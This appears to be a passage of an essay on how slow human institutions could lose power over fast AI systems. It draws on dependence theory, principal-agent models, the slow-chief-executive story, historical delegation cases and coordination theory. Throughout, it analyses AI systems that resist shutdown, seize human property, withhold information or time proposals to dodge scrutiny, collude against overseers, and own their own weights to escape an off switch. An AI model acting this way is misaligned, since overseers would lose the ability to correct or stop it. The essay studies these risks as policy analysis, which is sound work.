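Emerson lists four changes that help the weaker side of an unbalanced relationship, and all four have a counterpart here.

1. The weaker side can want less. A city could decide that it doesn't need AI agents to set its bus timetables every hour.
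2. It can find alternatives. A hospital could keep a second supplier and staff who practise ordering drugs by hand. If these preparations reduce the cost of stopping from 200 to 40, the 5 per cent risk is again enough to make stopping worthwhile.
3. It can make the stronger side want more of what it provides. A developer could build agents that value a good record with their customers, although an agent that wants more also has more reasons to resist.
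4. It can take away the stronger side's alternatives, usually by forming a coalition. An agent can't escape one data centre by moving to another if all of them refuse to run it.

Emerson distinguishes these changes from "cost reduction", in which the weaker side stops minding what the stronger side demands. An office that gets used to accepting its agents' decisions may feel less conflict, but it depends on the agents as much as before.

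Alternatives to an AI system cost money every year and seem useless until something goes wrong. A hospital that keeps staff able to order drugs by hand pays them to practise a job that software does more cheaply. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect companies and individuals to stop investing in human skills even before AI can fully replace them, because the skills will soon lose their value. The hospital could then lose its fallback before deciding whether it needs one.

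### Chips, power and repair

AI systems would depend much less on people if machines could make chips, supply electricity and do repairs on their own. All three are partly automated, but people still do the least repetitive work.

| Work | What machines mostly do already | What still needs people |
|---|---|---|
| Making chips | Carry silicon wafers between tools and run each step | Building factories, and making, installing and repairing the tools |
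| Supplying power | Run solar and wind farms and balance the grid from moment to moment | Building power stations, making transformers and mending lines |
| Repairing data centres | Find faulty chips and move work to healthy ones | Replacing chips, cables and pumps |

Chip-making is probably the furthest from working without people. A modern chip factory has few people on its production floor, but the machines that print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips all come from one company, ASML in the Netherlands. Each machine contains about 100,000 parts from a long chain of suppliers. An AI system that controlled a chip factory would still need ASML's engineers and spare parts, and the firms that make those parts.

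Electricity supply comes closer to working without people, at least in calm weather. A solar farm can run for weeks with nobody on site. After a storm, though, crews have to clear trees and repair lines, and a new large transformer can take years to arrive.

In 2024, Meta reported that the training of its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips had stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours, mostly because of faulty hardware. Software dealt with nearly all of these stoppages, and people had to intervene substantially only three times. But software can only work around a broken chip, so without anyone to replace the chips, the number of working ones would keep falling.

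Nobody had fully automated any of these three chains by 2026. Robots are good at repeating a movement in a place built for them, but finding and fixing a leak behind a rack of computers is different every time. Dean Ball expects that building AI into physical systems will take decades. That seems reasonable for the whole chain, though AI could shorten that time by designing better robots.

How quickly each shortage takes effect also matters. A data centre that loses power has batteries and usually some diesel, so it may last a day or two. If it loses only its supply of new chips, it can run for years on the old ones. Governments that want to stop a dangerous system quickly need control of its electricity or its computers, because a ban on chip exports would take effect much too late. A city whose food deliveries depend on AI agents might be in serious trouble within a week if the agents stopped.

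An AI system could also get repairs done without robots by paying people. It would still depend on people, but much less on any particular government, because it could hire technicians in another country. And a government can lose its power to stop a system long before the system can manage without people, if stopping it would do too much damage. Institutions can hand over work to software in months, but replacing the world's electricians and chip engineers means building new machines and factories. So there may be a long period in which people and AI systems could each ruin the other.

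### Living off faster producers

Even if institutions eventually can't switch AI systems off, people might still be safe as owners, because an owner doesn't have to be quick. Someone who looks at his shares once a year still receives the dividends, as long as other people respect his claim to them.

In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson defended this view in *Prefer Law to Values*. Most of his students had told him they wanted future robots to be weak, stupid and easy to kill. Experts he met at a workshop were happy with capable robots but thought it very important for them to have the right values. Hanson disagreed with both groups. He asked readers to imagine having to move to another country. He argued that they would want to do well there without fear of robbery or murder, and wouldn't pick a country because its people were short and sickly or study surveys of the inhabitants' values.

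Hanson compares robots only somewhat more capable than people to good immigrants, who are useful partners if they obey the law. He compares living with vastly more capable robots to retiring abroad. Retirees have little work to offer, so they mainly need the locals to respect their property. If robots use the same law with people as among themselves, he expects humanity's "retirement income" to buy a comfortable place in a very rich world.

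The comparison with retirees abroad shows what people would need, but it also assumes a lot. Retirees have embassies, and the locals have ageing parents and expect to grow old themselves. One reader of Hanson's essay objected that fair markets have existed only where something stopped the powerful from cheating, so the law would also have to prevent any one group from taking all the power.

### Why a stronger party might keep the law

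In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026), a lawyer and a philosopher, propose a reason for AI systems to obey the law. They argue that today's law would probably put people and AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, though both would be better off at peace. A promise not to attack wouldn't solve this. *Beyond Control*, which summarises the argument, calls a peace based on such promises extremely fragile, because a slight change in the balance of power could end it.

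Salib and Goldstein would therefore give AI systems the rights companies already have to make contracts, own property and sue over certain harms. People and AI systems could then make many small trades, and each side would lose the gains from future trades if it attacked the other.

As an invented example, suppose an AI system would gain 10 by seizing everything people own, and gains 1 a year from trading with them. If there is always a 95 per cent chance that trade will last another year, the trade is worth 20 in total, so the system gains more by keeping the peace. But if people's work becomes nearly worthless and the system gains only 0.1 a year, the trade is worth 2, and the system gains more by seizing everything.

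Much depends on whether AI systems will still have a use for human work. In a discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a reader asked whether AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. The reply was that this depends partly on whether people keep a comparative advantage, which means being less far behind at some jobs than at others. Suppose an agent can write 100 reports or inspect 50 machines in an hour, and a person can do one of either. An inspection takes the agent as long as two reports, so it gains by trading anything less than two reports for a person's inspection. But if running another copy of the agent costs £1 an hour, an inspection costs 2 pence, and nobody will pay a person more than that. People could therefore keep a comparative advantage and still not earn enough to live on.

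Assadi tries to make his case without assuming that AI systems need human work. In the AXRP interview he accepts that people may live entirely off what they own, and argues that AI systems would leave them alone because robbing them would frighten every other owner. He puts the value of all property in Alaska at about a trillion dollars. The other 49 American states could change the constitution and take it, but everyone else would then wonder who was next, and people who expect to lose what they earn work less. He gives the example of Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and factories. Industrial output fell by about 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so these figures overstate the effect of confiscation alone.

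The interviewer, Daniel Filan, replied that Alaskans work and are much like other Americans, whereas AI systems could draw an obvious line between those who do useful work and those who don't, and rob only the second group. Assadi answered that no system would be sure of remaining useful. Newer systems will eventually make today's useful ones obsolete, leaving them, like people, with savings and no work to offer. They would therefore be foolish to help set a precedent for robbing those who do no useful work. Filan pointed out that this argument relies on AI continuing to progress. It also relies on older systems being unable to upgrade themselves, though Assadi asked why people couldn't be upgraded too.

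The British settlement of Australia is an awkward case for Assadi. Settlers had secure property among themselves while they took land from Aboriginal people, whom colonial law did not recognise as its owners. The settlers did not fear that they would lose their own land next, because they saw themselves as a different kind of people. AI systems might likewise see humans as different from themselves. So an obsolete AI system may be a good ally for human owners, but only if the other systems put both in the same category.

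### Owning the off switch

Property rights for AI systems could also remove the dependence that gives institutions power over them. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that an AI system should own the computers it needs and its weights, the numbers set by training that determine how it behaves. Nobody could lawfully take these away. The paper expects loyalty in return because there will be many different AI systems, and each will want the law's protection against the others as well as against people. That may be true, but under Emerson's theory institutions would be giving up a great deal of power, because a system that owned its own computers would depend on institutions only for electricity, repairs and the enforcement of its rights.

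*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that giving AI systems rights need not outlaw an off switch, because human rights often conflict and courts are used to balancing them under fair procedures. For a slow institution, the order of these procedures would matter a great deal. Police can arrest a suspect first and prove the case later. If a law similarly let officials switch off an AI system at once and gave it a hearing afterwards, the court could take months without putting anyone in danger, whereas a system entitled to a hearing first could keep acting until the verdict.

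### When nobody needs people

Kulveit and colleagues think property and law are themselves at risk. In their view, economies and states have served people fairly well because they depended on people, and that dependence would weaken as AI took over the work, even if no AI system tried to seize power.

In the United States, consumers account for around 70 per cent of spending, and about 60 per cent of national output has gone to labour for over a century. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people earn that money by working. If AI does the work, they will no longer have wages to spend on what they want. People may also notice the problem late. In one simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first as AI spreads and then collapse before automation is complete.

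States have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even dictators need guards who will obey them, and those guards may refuse to shoot at their neighbours. The need for skilled workers and willing soldiers has also given rulers a reason to provide schools and some political rights. Countries that live on oil money are a partial preview of what AI could change, because their governments can pay for themselves without taxing most citizens and tend to be less answerable to them. Taxes on AI profits could have the same effect, and automated police would not refuse orders.

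Competition would drive much of this. It already gives companies a reason to drop human approval, and a country that relies on people for its defence may fall behind its rivals. State support for citizens who have lost their wages could make matters worse, because it solves the economic problem by making them depend on the state just when the state depends less on them.

*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that if machines replace human labour, society will have less reason to care about people, and those who already have power will be harder to remove. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all the work people do.

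### Replies to gradual disempowerment

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that human wages may disappear but argues that some people would keep power. People who own companies, land and data centres would still receive income from them, and could have AI systems invest it well. Even if AI systems earned wages, they would be so easy to copy that competition might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems. Governments could also tax AI earnings at more than 50 per cent. Davidson therefore expects a small group of owners and officials to end up with most of the power, unless the AI systems pursue goals of their own.

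His first point assumes that AI systems own nothing, which Salib and Goldstein would change. Owners' share of wealth could also shrink even if nobody robbed them. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* gives the example of industrialists, who started with much less than the old landowners but soon overtook them because factories earned more than land. If old fortunes make up 99 per cent of all wealth and grow by 3 per cent a year, while new ones make up 1 per cent and grow by 30 per cent, the new ones overtake the old in just under 20 years. People with good AI advisers could move their money into the new businesses, as Davidson expects, but only if those businesses are open to them.

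Owning something in name may not bring much say over it either. The British tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King doesn't set the taxes or decide how to spend them. Managers and officials can likewise gain control over what others formally own. Davidson answers that the leaders of a few countries and companies would see this coming, since honest AI systems could warn them, and would be few enough to reach an agreement. This is plausible if the leaders have such systems and believe them, but Davidson also sketches a world in which people prefer AI systems that play down the danger.

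Davidson also thinks that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. That is true if the problem stays equally easy to stop, but this one gets harder to stop as institutions rely more on AI. A government that waits for clearer evidence may depend on AI too heavily to act when the evidence arrives.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the theory from a sociological standpoint because its feedback loops only ever make things worse, as though people would slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition. In reality they would form movements, demand laws and perhaps fight, and they might do so before AI systems can replace them, because people respond to what they expect. A rumour that a bank will fail can ruin even a sound bank by making its customers withdraw their money. The kings fit this view better than the theory of quiet decline, since Parliament's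 side executed Charles I in 1649 and Parliament replaced his son James II forty years later.

This is a good objection to the idea that people would lose power without noticing, but weaker evidence that they would win if they resisted. A strike is powerful when an employer needs the strikers, so resistance is most likely to work early, while most people still have jobs and armies still need soldiers. Jedlička claims only that events could unfold in more ways than the gradual scenarios allow, not that conflict would end well.

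### Claims without contributions

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, point out that rich countries already support many people whose work has little market value, including disabled people and above all the elderly. They argue that no law of nature prevents this from continuing when almost nobody works. Rich taxpayers help enforce taxes on one another, since the taxes of those who pay fund the courts that pursue those who don't.

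The elderly are a favourable case, however, because most of them worked, many vote, and the workers who support them hope for the same treatment later. No country has yet supported a population in which almost everyone produces nothing. Trammell and Ho understand why people would want a stronger guarantee than an arrangement among the wealthy.

The main proposals can be ranked by how much control they would give people over the machines and companies that produce their income. A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, gives people very little control beyond their votes. A state investment fund gives the government a shareholder's say in companies, including those that move abroad. If citizens own shares directly, they don't need the state to pass on the dividends, though they still need someone to enforce their claim.

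The most extreme proposal gives each citizen some valuable equipment and a switch that can shut it down or even destroy it. Trammell and Ho admit that this may sound cartoonish and would be very dangerous if done badly. But it would restore something like the right to strike, because people could withdraw their machines as they now withdraw their work. They wouldn't need to be quick or clever, as long as nobody could bypass the switches and they had enough savings to live on while the machines were off. Their power would depend on how easily others could replace the machines. If automated factories could build new ones without switches in a month, the other side would lose a month's production in a strike.

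## Ruling through faster subordinates

Governments and firms have long compensated for their slowness by delegating. A king who could not be everywhere sent a governor, and a company that cannot watch a thousand AI agents will be tempted to put another AI agent in charge of them. Whether the institution still has power then depends on what it can get a better-informed subordinate to do.

In what economists call the principal-agent problem, a principal gets someone to act for her, but the two of them want somewhat different things and she can't see everything he does or knows. For example, a homeowner asks a builder whether her roof needs replacing. The builder knows the answer, but he earns more if it is yes. She can watch him, pay him by results or ask a second builder, but each takes time or money. Economists call the builder the "agent". To avoid confusion with AI agents, "subordinate"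 here means anyone or anything in his position, including an AI system.

### The right to decide

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's directors, but the directors often follow the top executives, who often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose.

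In their model, a superior and a subordinate choose one project from several. Some projects would be very bad for one or both of them, and at first they can't tell the projects apart. The superior finds out what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. If she finds out, she picks her own favourite. If only he does, he proposes his favourite and she accepts it, because a blind choice of her own would probably be worse. If neither finds out, nothing happens. The subordinate's proposal therefore prevails with probability

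(1 − E)·e

Suppose a minister has time to understand 2 per cent of the proposals that reach her, and the AI system that writes them understands 90 per cent. Then E is 0.02 and e is 0.9, so the system's proposal prevails in 0.98 × 0.9, or about 88 per cent, of cases. Out of 1,000 decisions, the minister makes 20 and the system effectively makes 882, even though she keeps all her formal authority. In the other 98, neither knows enough to act.

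Those rights matter less than one might expect. Aghion and Tirole point out that who holds formal authority makes a difference only when both sides are informed, which here happens in 1.8 per cent of cases (0.02 × 0.9). If a new law gave the minister's right to the AI system, and both kept investigating proposals as hard as before, at most 18 decisions in 1,000 would change.

She may also be better off this way. Aghion and Tirole use α for the average share of her best possible gain that she gets when the subordinate chooses. If α is 0.9, the minister gets about 81 per cent of what perfect decisions would bring her. If she worked alone and understood half the proposals, she would get 50 per cent. So if power means getting one's way on what matters, she can lose most of her real authority and still keep much of her power while α stays high. But she would have to examine the proposals herself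 to notice that α had fallen.

The superior also gains less from checking as her subordinate improves. In the model, finding out the facts is worth (1 − αe)·B to her, where B is her gain from the best project and e is the chance that the subordinate is informed. If B is 100 and α is 0.9, finding out for herself is worth 55 when the subordinate is informed half the time and 19 when he is informed 90 per cent of the time. If α and e both reach 0.99, it is worth only 2. A sensible superior therefore checks a good subordinate less, even if nobody deceives her.

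Overload and urgency make this worse. A superior with more subordinates can learn less about each one's work. If a project will soon be out of date, each hour she spends investigating it wastes more of its value, so she approves it sooner, sometimes without looking at all. AI agents can cause both problems because they can be numerous and fast.

The model also gives a reason why an able subordinate might withhold information from his superior. Better information makes her more likely to overrule him, so he gains from helping her only if her choices would give him, on average, more than a fraction e of the benefit he would get from his own best outcome. When e is 0.9, that means more than 90 per cent. This assumes that the subordinate pursues his own benefit, which a well-trained AI system might not do.

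An uninformed superior can still protect herself if she knows that one possible project would harm her. She can refuse every proposal until the subordinate proves that his is not the harmful one. This works only with what Aghion and Tirole call hard information, which she can verify without effort once she has it. If an AI system proposes a bridge, its load calculations are fairly hard information because another engineer can repeat them, but its forecast that the bridge will revive the town is soft information.

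### The slow chief executive

In *Control Inversion* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre uses a story about a chief executive to argue that people could not control superintelligent AI. Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. In the story, the chief executive of an ordinary company with human staff experiences time at one-fiftieth of the company's speed.

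When she sleeps for what feels like eight hours, 400 hours pass at the company, or more than two weeks. A phone call that feels to her like ten minutes takes the person at the other end more than eight hours, a full working day. If she then reads for what feels like eight hours, at two minutes a page, she gets through 240 pages, and somebody has to have summarized more than two weeks of everyone's work in them. A year at the company feels to her like a week. The company is also growing rapidly, so she has more to catch up on each time she wakes.

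Her staff can't wait two weeks for every signature. According to the summary in *Import AI 435*, a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, they develop well-meaning ways to "route around" her and try to move as much of her freedom to act as possible to the company itself, so that it can run in real time. The finance director might ask for permission to spend up to a limit without her, and later for a higher limit. A committee might start settling things "subject to confirmation". An assistant might write summaries to help her use her time well, and so decide what she hears about. By the end of her week she may still sign whatever legally needs her signature, but she would mostly be confirming what others did months ago.

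Aguirre says that meaningful human control requires the ability to understand a system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. The slow chief executive still has the right to do the last four, but she no longer understands the company well enough to know when she should. The minister with an E of 0.02 had the same problem. Her speed ratio of 50 is also modest compared with the ratio of 360 in the earlier example.

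Most of this can happen without bad intent. She can't read everything, however honest her staff are, and they work around her because customers are waiting. Competition also pushes them to do this, since a department that waits for her will lose business to a rival that doesn't wait. Some management writers already recommend the first steps in this direction. Cheek argues in *No One Works Here* for deliberately removing people from decisions that machines make better and faster. A commentary in Fortune (2026) says that executives should set goals and constraints and leave problem-solving to the people and agents closest to the work. That may be good advice for each company that follows it.

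Other parts of the story would need staff whose goals conflict with hers. They might hide a plan, or resist when she tries to dismiss them. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a subordinate may hold back a project his superior would dislike until she has little time to examine it, although a suspiciously late proposal could make her examine it more closely. A subordinate fifty times faster than his superior could time the proposal very well.

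So the slow chief executive can lose real authority even if her staff mean well, but this need not be a disaster. If they want what she wants, she may simply become rich. Aguirre goes further and argues that the difference in speed and depth of thought would make control of a superintelligence "impossible or meaningless" even if its goals were perfectly aligned with ours. He treats control and alignment as separate. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he gave the example of employees who disagree with their chief executive about many things but still do what she says. The slow chief executive, by contrast, has hardly any control over her staff, even if they share her aims.

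The story is less convincing about rare and important choices. The newsletter Understanding AI argues that AI systems will take over tactical decisions, while generals and other people will keep strategic ones, such as what kinds of targets to attack. A reader objected that this assumes a limit to AI's intelligence. But even a very slow chief executive has time for a few strategic decisions. If the company chooses a new market only once every five years, she has five of her own weeks to think about it. By then, though, many smaller decisions have already narrowed her choice. If the staff have hired 500 people in Brazil by the time she considers whether to enter Brazil, saying no has become expensive.

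### Kings, shoguns and generals

Many rulers have depended on subordinates stronger than themselves. None of these subordinates thought faster than their rulers, so the cases are better evidence about delegation than about differences in speed.

The Merovingian kings of the Franks gradually left government to an official called the mayor of the palace. By the end of the seventh century the mayors led the armies and controlled much of the royal land, and several kings came to the throne as children. Einhard, who wrote in the ninth century, describes the last kings as giving ambassadors answers that others had taught them. He served the family that replaced them, so he had a reason to make them look useless. The mayor Pippin asked the pope whether a man without power should have the title of king, and in 751 he took the crown and sent the king, Childeric III, to a monastery.

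Japan's emperors lost real authority for much longer but kept the throne. Military rulers called shoguns governed in the emperor's name for most of the period from 1192 to 1868. Some shoguns became figureheads too, and a family of regents ruled for them. In 1868 the last shogun's enemies overthrew his government in the emperor's name. The emperor's formal authority had stayed available for nearly seven centuries to anyone strong enough to use it, but the people who used it in 1868 did most of the ruling afterward.

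Many Muslim rulers tried to make their soldiers loyal by buying them as slaves. The soldiers came from far away, often as boys, and had no local land or relatives, so they were supposed to depend entirely on their master. In 861 Turkish guards murdered the caliph al-Mutawakkil, and over the next nine years the soldiers helped install and depose four more caliphs. In 1250 slave soldiers called Mamluks killed the sultan of Egypt, then ruled the country until 1517. In both cases, the soldiers' training had made them loyal to one another as well as to their master, and he had no other army that could stop them.

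Armies have obeyed civilians who could never have beaten them in a fight. In April 1951 President Truman dismissed Douglas MacArthur, the famous general commanding the United Nations forces in Korea, who had publicly opposed his policy, and MacArthur gave up his command. India and Pakistan are a better comparison because they divided the army of British India in 1947 and so began with similar officers and traditions. Pakistan's generals have seized power several times, while India's never have. In *Army and Nation* (2015), the political scientist Steven Wilkinson attributes much of the difference to India's broad and well-organised ruling party, and also credits early steps to keep the army in check, such as abolishing the post of commander-in-chief.

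| Ruler | Whom the soldiers depended on | Could the ruler replace the subordinate? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last Merovingian kings | Mostly the mayors | No | The mayor became king |
| Japanese emperors | Mostly the shoguns and their lords | Rarely | The emperors remained as figureheads |
| Masters of slave soldiers | Their master, and then their own officers | Often not, for lack of another army | Soldiers deposed rulers and sometimes took over |
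| Indian governments | The civilian state | Yes | The army obeyed |
| Truman | The federal government | Yes, at once | The general obeyed |

The obedient armies were no weaker or less able than the others. Their soldiers depended on the civilian government for pay and promotion, and the government could replace their general. MacArthur also grew up in a system where officers expected to obey civilians, and if he had tried to disobey, thousands of people would each have had to decide whether to follow him. A handful of famous cases can't prove that these factors caused the obedience, but the cases fit Emerson's idea that one side's power comes from the other side's dependence on it.

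An institution that delegates to AI systems can copy some of these safeguards by keeping control of the systems' computers and arranging for a quick replacement. It can't count on the soldiers' refusal to cooperate, because an AI system that manages copies of itself may not need any person's cooperation. The slave soldiers are a warning about relying on loyalty alone, since their masters also chose them for having no other ties and trained them from an early age.

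### OpenAI's board in 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had a clear right to dismiss him because it ran the non-profit that controlled the business, and investors such as Microsoft had no vote.

By the following Monday, Microsoft had offered Altman a job, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to join him there unless the board resigned. The board named two interim chief executives in three days, but late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

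The board's formal authority was not really in dispute. It could have insisted on its decision, but it might have been left with a company that had hardly any staff. Employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell some of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. The board had not been well informed either. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said it learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

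The board did get some concessions, as Altman at first stayed off the new board and accepted an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that his conduct had not required his removal. The directors might have won if they had explained themselves better or had a successor whom the staff accepted. They lost within five days even though everyone involved worked at human speed.

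### Do abler subordinates take more?

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a gradual loss of control in *What failure looks like*. He expected AI systems to become very good at producing results people can measure, such as reported profits, while things people want but can't easily measure suffer. He also expected some systems to seek influence for its own sake, and thought many of them might fail people at the same time.

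The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, treating Christiano's scenario as a principal-agent problem. He said he knew of nothing in the economics of such problems to suggest that they become disastrous when subordinates get cleverer. Subordinates usually gain a "rent", which is pay above the minimum that would make the job worth doing. The rent comes from knowing things the principal doesn't, and it is normally limited.

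An invented example shows how ability can matter in either direction. Suppose careful work costs a subordinate £40 in effort and succeeds 90 per cent of the time, while careless work costs him nothing and seems to succeed 50 per cent of the time. His employer sees only apparent success, so she pays a bonus for that. The bonus has to be at least £100 to make careful work worthwhile, because careful work raises his chance of getting it by 40 percentage points. With a £100 bonus, he earns £90 on average, which leaves him a rent of £50 after the cost of his effort.

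If he gets better at the job, so that careful work always succeeds, a bonus of £80 is enough and his rent falls to £40. If he instead gets better at making careless work look good, so that it seems to succeed 80 per cent of the time, the bonus has to rise to £400 and his rent rises to £320, which may be more than the work is worth. So an employer should worry less about how clever her subordinate is than about whether he is improving faster at the work or at appearing to do it.

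Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson found in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020) that the literature does not settle the dispute. Economists have rarely modelled a weak principal with a far more capable agent, and their results often change when the assumptions change slightly. Their models also usually assume that courts will enforce the contract and that the agent works for pay, neither of which would have to be true of a powerful AI system. The agent's rent is also too narrow a measure of the danger, because a system could do much more harm than it earns.

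Hanson seems to be right that the research does not predict a disaster, but it says little about the case that worries Christiano. Hanson and Christiano are also measuring different things. In Aghion and Tirole's model, if e rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while E stays at 0.02 and α at 0.9, the superior's gain rises from 46 to 81 per cent of the maximum, and the subordinate's share of the decisions rises from 49 to 88 per cent. An abler subordinate can leave his superior both better off and less in charge. People have also tolerated rents partly because other people received them. If AI systems received them and could spend them on their own goals, humanity as a whole would lose that wealth.

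### Faster advisers

One reply to the story of the slow chief executive is that she could have fast assistants of her own. They could read every report, compare it with the accounts, pick out the few decisions that need her and follow her instructions while she sleeps. Institutions could use AI systems in the same way to shorten their latency and raise their E.

Governments have begun to try this, mostly for routine work. In 2025 the British government said that Microsoft's Copilot had saved 20,000 civil servants an average of 26 minutes a day in a trial. An evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that such savings made people more productive. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the American transport department planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, which could produce a draft in about 20 minutes. Officials would still have to review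 the drafts, so the plan would move the delay to the review or tempt them to read less carefully.

Governments and state-owned funds are also starting to give AI systems formal roles on cabinets and boards. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced that an AI system would become an advisory member of its cabinet, and of the boards of federal bodies and state companies, from January 2026. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund gave an AI system a vote on its board in October 2025. These are mainly announcements, and there is little evidence yet on whether decisions improved. The vote may also matter less than it seems, because the other directors can outvote the system. An AI system without a vote could still influence every director's vote by writing their briefing papers.

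Adding an adviser shifts real authority again, this time to the adviser, because the superior usually has to take its word. Suppose an AI adviser raises the minister's E from 0.02 to 0.5. She now appears to decide 50 per cent of cases herself, and the system that writes the proposals decides only 45 per cent. But she still has time to understand only 2 per cent on her own. In the other 48 per cent she relies on the adviser, and she is unlikely to notice if it is wrong or is pursuing a different goal.

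*What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, from Aguirre's earlier essay *Keep the Future Human*, describes how this could happen to a chief executive or military commander whose rivals use AI aides. His own aides' advice is good "over and over again", until he only clicks "yes, go ahead". He might like to stop and think, but he is afraid of falling behind, so he gives control away without anyone having to take it. Aguirre assumes the aides are far more capable than people, and a commander with less reliable aides would have good reason to keep questioning them.

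People don't always check even when checking is easy. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte refunded part of its fee to the Australian government for a report, partly produced with AI, that contained invented references. References are about as easy to check as information gets, since anyone can look them up, but the government had published the report before an academic noticed the problem.

A second adviser could help the minister choose which cases to examine. Suppose she has time for 2 per cent of them. If the two systems give conflicting advice in 10 per cent of cases and she picks only from those, she can examine a fifth of the disagreements. Without the second adviser, she would be picking almost at random from all cases. The comparison helps only if the systems don't usually make the same mistakes and don't cooperate against her. She should also examine a few cases on which they agree,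 since that is the only way to find out what both have missed.

She can also insist on hard information and reject whatever the systems can't prove in a way her staff can verify. That would restore some force to her formal authority. But she would have to turn down good proposals that rest on soft information, and many of a government's most important decisions, such as whether to trust another country's promise, depend almost entirely on it.

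## Coordination among the ruled and among the rulers

A minister who checks one AI adviser against another relies on the two not working together. Rulers have always relied on a similar lack of coordination among their subjects, who could overthrow them if enough acted at once.

In his 1741 essay *Of the First Principles of Government*, the philosopher David Hume found it surprising how easily the many let a few people govern them. He argued that the governed always have more force, so the governors have only "opinion" to support them, meaning people's beliefs about whether the government is useful and who has a right to power and property. Even a despot needs some of this support. Hume thought that a sultan of Egypt might drive unarmed subjects like animals, but had to win over the mamluks who carried the weapons.

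Hume points out that even a tyrant is one man and can personally hurt only the people within his reach. Everyone else fears him because they expect others to obey him. A state's organised force depends on the same expectation. A soldier who hates the king may obey him for years because he believes the other soldiers will.

### Waiting for someone to start

Sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) gives each person in a crowd a threshold, the number of others who have to join a riot before he does. People have different thresholds because some have more to gain and others are more afraid of arrest. The risk of arrest falls as more people riot.

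A crowd of 100 people in a square might include one person with a threshold of 0, one with a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window without waiting for anyone. The person with a threshold of 1 sees one rioter and joins in. The person with a threshold of 2 then sees two rioters and joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would be willing to join a single rioter, so he would riot alone. The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter imagines newspapers describing the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

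A ruler therefore can't tell how discontented his subjects are from how many of them rebel. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives a more extreme case, a group in which everybody has a threshold of 1. Its members are much keener to act than Granovetter's crowd, but each of them waits for someone else to act first.

Real people don't follow their thresholds so exactly. Macy and Evtushenko let chance play a part by giving each person this probability of joining in:

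1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

Here T is the person's threshold and L is the share of the crowd already rioting, both as percentages, and m is how strictly people keep to their thresholds. In the altered crowd, two people have a threshold of 2. If m is 0.2, one of the values in the paper, each has a 45 per cent chance of joining the lone rioter at the next step, so the riot can easily get past the gap that stopped it before. In the paper's simulations, a little randomness made the result more predictable, and it could start a riot in a crowd with nobody willing to go first. Both effects were much stronger in larger groups.

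Willing rebels also have to know about one another. Suppose Ann, Bob, Carl and Dan would each rebel if at least three of the four did, and they live around a courtyard where each knows only the views of the neighbours on either side. Ann knows that Bob and Dan are willing, which makes three with herself. But Bob doesn't know Dan's view, and for all Ann knows, Carl is against rebelling. Bob would then know of only two willing people, himself and Ann, and would stay at home. So Ann can't count on Bob and stays at home too, and the others reason likewise. If Ann, Bob and Dan met in one room and told each other they were willing, they would rebel. A government that bans meetings and censors newspapers makes this harder.

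### Hidden discontent

Subjects may also lie about their views. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) calls this preference falsification. In his model, people choosing a public position weigh the rewards and punishments it brings against the discomfort of pretending. They ignore the chance of changing the government, because one person's support makes almost no difference.

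Suppose, with invented numbers, that pretending to support the government does a clerk 4 units of harm. Opposing it openly does him 10 units of harm if he is alone, and 1 unit less for each tenth of the public already openly opposed. He stays quiet until more than 60 per cent of the public openly opposes the government. A colleague who hates the government more, and who suffers 7 units of harm from pretending, speaks out once open opposition passes 30 per cent. Each person who speaks out reduces the harm others would face for doing the same, so a government that nearly everyone praises can lose most of its support within weeks.

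Kuran's main example is the Iranian revolution. In September 1977, sixteen months before the shah fled, a CIA study described Iran as an island of stability. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately told associates in the spring of 1978 that the shah would survive. As late as December 1978, Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired the following April, by which time he was ruling Iran.

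The theory explains why such events surprise people, but it is hard to test because people hide their private views. Nor can a government use it to predict when a revolution will come. This is bad for a slow institution, because its subjects' coordination problem may protect it for decades and then stop protecting it before it has time to respond.

### Keeping subjects apart

Rulers can make it harder for their subjects to coordinate by treating some better than others. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, describes the defence of citizens' rights as a coordination problem that citizens find difficult to solve unaided because their positions differ.

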